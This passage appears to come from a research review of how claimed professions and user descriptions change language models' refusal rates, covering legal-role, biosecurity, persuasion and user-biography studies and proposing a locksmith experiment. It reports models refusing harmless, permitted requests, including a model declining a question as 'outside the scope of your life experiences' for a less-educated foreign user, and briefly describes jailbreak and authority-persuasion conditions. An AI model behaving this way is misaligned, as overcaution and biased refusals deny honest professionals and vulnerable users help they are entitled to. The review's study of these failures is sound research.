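Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when their requests already sounded dangerous. To rule this out, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove the mention and keep the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a drop of roughly 11 refusals. In one example, a student preparing for a competition wanted a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network. Llama refused the original request but helped after the rewriting model changed "competition"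 to "challenge" and replaced the training of "cyber athletes" with a wish to improve "our skills".

This is the study's best evidence that mentioning permission causes refusals. However, Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting prompts that the models had refused, and they don't report resending the originals unchanged for comparison. Part of the fall in refusals could therefore be due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt.

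The study also relied on searches for set phrases. It counted "our network" as a sign of authorisation and "potentially malicious" as a sign of refusal, although a helpful answer about malware could easily contain the second phrase. In a check of 200 responses, the phrase search flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers flagged 35%. The true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones, but the difference between the two groups of prompts could still be real.

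All three models date from 2024. Newer models still refuse some legitimate security work. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 did so in two or three of every five runs. This result doesn't show whether stating a role would have reduced the refusals.

### A legal role before harmless prompts

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested the effect of a stated profession more directly. They took 1,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, on subjects such as violence and crime, and put a sentence in front of each. In one version the user was a defence lawyer, and in another, legal counsel for a national supreme court. A third version was a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules by telling it that the usual restrictions didn't apply.

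The four models were small enough to run on a single computer, which a court might prefer for confidential files. The table shows how often each refused in English.

| Model | Nothing added | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
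| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Kucherenko and colleagues report that a legal role multiplied refusals by 2 to 20. In the table, the increase is at most about 2.6-fold. The larger increases come from single subjects and from French, in which the court role raised Apertus's refusals from 1.4% to 25.1%, compared with 1.9% to 3.5% in German. Qwen rarely refused in any language, with or without a role.

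The researchers then split the facts of 200 real Swiss criminal judgments into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. Adding the court role raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Apertus's rate rose most in French, from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the role, so the large effect on Gemma in the table did not appear with real documents.

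A court clerk who used Llama in English would get far more work done by not saying where they worked.

### Larger models and filters

Larger commercial models don't clearly do better. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same questions about designing proteins and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. In a smaller test with five of the models, they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to state that the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work.

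When told about the credential, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of harmless prompts, up from 41.7% under the study's usual instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 100%, up from 91.7%. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused none, but they had refused almost none under the usual instructions.

Each Claude figure comes from only 12 prompts, each sent five times. Weidener and colleagues write that the confidence intervals for Sonnet don't overlap, but the printed intervals, 30.1–54.3% and 49.0–72.9%, do. So the evidence that the statement increased refusals is weak, but there is no sign that it reduced them. The lack of evidence for a reduction is striking because the statement came from the developer, who is better placed than an anonymous user to know whether it is true.

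A stated role may not help because a filter run by the model's provider can block the request before the model reasons about it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of models and software on 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%, and most refusals came from such filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

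Such filters seem to react to words like "pathogen". If so, adding "I'm a virologist" gives them another word to react to, and they can't check whether the claim is true. Weidener and colleagues think a similar filter caused most of the Claude refusals in their study.

### Evidence that authority can raise compliance

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an authority figure raised compliance from 25% to 35%, although the authority was a character in the prompt rather than a user claiming a credential.

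That difference alone may explain the conflicting results. A model that plays out a scene may defer to an expert character, as people in stories often do, without inferring anything about the user. Nobody has tested this by giving the same authority to a character in one prompt and to the user in another.

### Other ways to reconcile the results

The studies also used different kinds of requests. Meincke and colleagues asked for help that models should refuse and usually did refuse, so compliance could rise a lot. Kucherenko and colleagues mostly used harmless prompts that the models already answered about nine times out of ten, so adding a legal role could lower that rate much more than raise it.

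This can't be the whole explanation. Llama refused 18.8% of the English court paragraphs when the prompt mentioned no role, so its refusals could have fallen when a role was added, but they rose.

The best test of this explanation would be to attach the same role to harmless and harmful versions of a request. Weidener and colleagues did this with three levels of risk. But the two Claude models refused every riskier prompt with or without the credential, and Mistral and Nova refused almost none, so the results from these four models can't show whether the effect of a credential depends on the risk.

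Model size doesn't explain the results well either. All of Kucherenko and colleagues' models were small, but Campbell and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger ones. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to take on one of 15 identities, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, while doing harmless classification tasks. The identities affected refusals less in more capable models, and the choice of model and task mattered more than size. But these were demographic identities that the models were told to adopt, and professions claimed by users may work differently.

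Kucherenko and colleagues tested wording more directly by paraphrasing both legal roles and retrying them on 200 English prompts about sex. Llama's refusals hardly changed, rising from 11 to 12 for the lawyer and from 15 to 16 for the court. Apertus's rose from 34 to 57 for the lawyer and from 29 to 55 for the court. Wording can therefore change the size of the effect a great deal, but every version produced more refusals than no role.

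However, every version also mentioned the law. The study didn't include a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "I'm writing from Leeds", or an unrelated profession, so it can't show whether the models reacted to the claimed authority or to the mention of lawyers and courts. That mention might make an innocent question about violence look like one about a real crime.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of permission because attackers often make them. They also suggest that an explanation may alert the model that the request is sensitive. They did not test either idea.

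The jailbreak results offer some indirect evidence. Llama refused more often after the jailbreak than after either legal role, as we would expect if it had learned to resist familiar tricks. That wouldn't explain Gemma's results, though. Gemma refused slightly less often after the jailbreak than with nothing added, and about twice as often after the court role. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with examples of attackers claiming authority and one without, and compare how they treat honest professionals.

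A model's learned distrust of such claims could be justified. If attackers are more likely than honest users to say "I'm authorised", the statement is evidence against honesty, with a likelihood ratio below 1. Campbell and colleagues could not test whether attackers are more likely to say it, because all their students were honest.

### Who gets the worse answers

Mistaken refusals affect some honest people more than others. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each question. Claude Opus, then Anthropic's leading model, refused 10.9% of questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

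| User described in the biography | Questions that Claude Opus refused |
|---|---|
| No biography | 3.6% |
| American, highly educated | 3.3% |
| American, less educated | 3.0% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.8% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% |

Neither a foreign background nor a lack of education made much difference alone. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such rise in refusals, but all three models answered at least some of the questions less accurately for less educated users. In one comparison, Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly when given no user biography and about 80% when the biography described an Iranian user with little education.

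Claude seems to have wrongly refused some questions because they didn't fit the user's described background. One user described a life of fishing and repairing cars in a Russian village, then asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs. Claude declined partly because the question was unrelated to the interests the user had mentioned. In another reply, it called a technical question "outside the scope of your life experiences". Claude gave the same facts to other users.

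Most of the biographies were invented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that they exaggerate. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But other early research also found that personal details changed refusals. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the user's stated age, gender and ethnicity. They also varied with the sports team the user supported, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from the team.

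More recently, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, examined the quality of 34 open models' answers to writing tasks. They used real Chinese prompts that another model had translated into better or worse English, and rated five aspects of the English, including vocabulary and spelling, on a four-point scale. A one-point higher rating on an aspect was generally associated with an answer 0.04–0.14 points better on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an improvement of about 0.21 points.

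Those differences are modest, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure refusals. But several disadvantages could add up in one message. A Polish locksmith in Leeds might get a poorer answer because of his English, and mentioning his trade might make the model less likely to answer at all. None of these studies tested whether professionals who write less fluently also gain less from stating their profession.

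### An experiment that would vary fit

Almost none of this research varies how well a role fits the request. Kucherenko and colleagues put the same legal roles before every prompt. Fuentes and Mueller varied the fit in their work on the expertise vector but didn't measure refusals.

The studies also do not compare honest and dishonest claimants, because Campbell and colleagues used only genuine students and Abbas and Xu used only false claims. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) pairs requests with different kinds of user, but it does so to find answers that would endanger the particular user asking.

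*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right design. It uses 11,712 prompts about food and eating disorders, each combining a statement about the user with a request, and varies the risk of each part separately. Some statements claim professional authority, but the study treats every such claim as misleading, so it can't show whether a model would treat a real dietitian differently from someone posing as one. The three models tested were also small and are now old.

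A better experiment would have two parts. In the first, researchers would write all the messages themselves and change one sentence at a time. A question about opening a safe might follow "I'm a locksmith", "I'm a florist" or "I'm writing from Leeds", or appear alone. A question about a restricted pesticide would follow the same sentences, so that each profession fitted one question and not the other.

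Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gave full answers this often:

| Claimed profession | Question about a safe | Question about a pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Locksmith | 70% | 60% |
| Florist | 50% | 80% |

The model gave a full answer an average of 75% of the time when the profession fitted the question and 55% when it didn't. Fit would then raise the rate of full answers by 20 percentage points. Both professions averaged 65%, so neither had an overall advantage. The neutral sentence would show whether adding any sentence at all changed the reply.

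The researchers could repeat this with questions that vary in risk, in fluent and less fluent English, and with the profession stated before or after a refusal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 10% to 15%, they would need nearly 700 questions for each condition, or fewer if they used the same questions in every condition.

Researchers studying how models respond to claimed professions should measure what the model does, not just ask whether it believes the user. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) found that eight models recognised 91% of the most disguised requests for help with research misconduct when asked about them directly, but refused only 33% when asked to carry them out. Researchers should also keep the form of the request fixed, because refusals rose from 52% to 88% when Meguimtsop and Acuna turned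 instructions into questions about whether the act was acceptable.

The second part would use real people. The researchers would recruit locksmiths through a trade association that could confirm their membership, and pay other people to pose as locksmiths. Everyone would try to get the same procedure from the model in their own words, and impostors who succeeded would earn a bonus. They could use any help, including another chatbot.

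The researchers could invent a safe, give the model its manual, and instruct the model to explain how to open it only to locksmiths, so that nobody learns to open a real one. This would test how well the model judges claims, but not how cautious it normally is, because a model following an explicit rule might behave differently from one relying on its training.

If the model gave the procedure to 80% of the locksmiths and 75% of the impostors, its decision would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.07, so it would barely distinguish the two groups. This could happen even if the first part had shown that fit strongly affected the model's replies, because all the impostors would have claimed a profession that fitted the request. If the model helped 80% of the locksmiths and only 30% of the impostors, the messages would contain useful evidence. The researchers could then show the successful messages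 to new impostors and see how much of the difference remained.
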